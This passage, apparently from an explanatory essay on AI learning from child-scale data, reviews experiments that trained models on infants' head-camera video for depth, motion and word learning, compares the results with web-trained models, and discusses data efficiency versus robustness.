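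The model correctly chose the further of two points more than 90% of the time. It also scored close to 100% in most parts of a test about hands moving objects, and did almost as well after training on 132 hours of video from a single child. It did substantially worse when the researchers hid equal shares of both frames in training. V-JEPA 2 in its original form did well on the test about hands, but not after training on the children's video.

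This is good evidence that the right structure can make up for a lack of data. It supports part of the case for built-in knowledge, although the structure is a way of learning and contains no facts about objects. Aw and colleagues see it as a compromise with Sutton's view, since evolution could have found such a structure by search. But people still had to write the procedure for extracting each kind of answer, so the model has no means of selecting what to extract in a new situation. The test about hands is also easy in one respect, because a prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame. The model also does not track hidden objects over time, which infants do in their first year.

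Learning what words mean from the same kind of video has proved much harder. Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of this video, one that matches pictures with words and one that writes captions. They also trained models on similar amounts of different material, and tested each model on words from its own training data, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training material | Match between words and pictures | Matching model | Caption-writing model |
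|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head-camera video | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional video | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The second column compares how well words fit the pictures that accompany them with how well they fit pictures chosen at random. It is 0 if the two sets of scores don't differ and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Captions describe what is in the picture, but what parents say often doesn't describe what the camera shows. In one recording that Wang and colleagues cite, the camera shows a chalk drawing while someone talks about a coat and protection from mud.

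To test whether the match between words and pictures matters, Lin and colleagues assigned captions to the wrong photographs. The matching model's score fell from 66.5% to 61.2% when three-quarters of the captions were wrong, and to 48.8% when all of them were. Mismatched words do harm, but the score fell only modestly even when most captions were wrong, so blurred pictures and short remarks may also have contributed to the failure on infants' video. Models trained on vast amounts of material from the Web scored between 78.8% and 93.4%, as Sutton's account would predict.

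Children do learn words from such scenes, and Lin and colleagues suggest that children use cues the models ignored, such as where a speaker is looking or pointing, and what happens when someone handles an object. That would fit Gopnik's account, but the experiment didn't test whether adding those cues helps the models. Others are trying built-in knowledge instead. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model biased towards finding objects before it connects them with words.

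None of these models had a child's full experience. Even 868 hours is only about 5% of the time a four-year-old has been awake, and a camera doesn't capture touch or the child's intentions. The models learned to judge depth and movement but failed at other tasks, and these results don't settle whether a machine with a child's whole experience would learn the rest.

### Learning from little data and coping with the new

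A system can learn from as little data as a child does without being as robust. The model that Wang and colleagues trained saw at most a few hundred hours of video, and its score dropped sharply on adults' video. GPT-5 learned from far more material, and its score dropped by less than one percentage point, probably because it had already seen many scenes like those in the adults' videos. But someone who needs a machine to work in both settings has little reason to care how much training it took.

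The amount of data a system needs matters more when it has to learn on the spot. A robot that needs a thousand attempts to learn how an unfamiliar latch works is not usefully robust, because it will have broken the latch or run out of time. Learning quickly on the spot is different from needing little data to learn language or vision in the first place. GPT-3 needed far more text than any person could read, yet it could use the verb "farduddle" after seeing a single definition. The number of attempts a child needs with an unfamiliar object is therefore a better target for robustness than the child's total experience.
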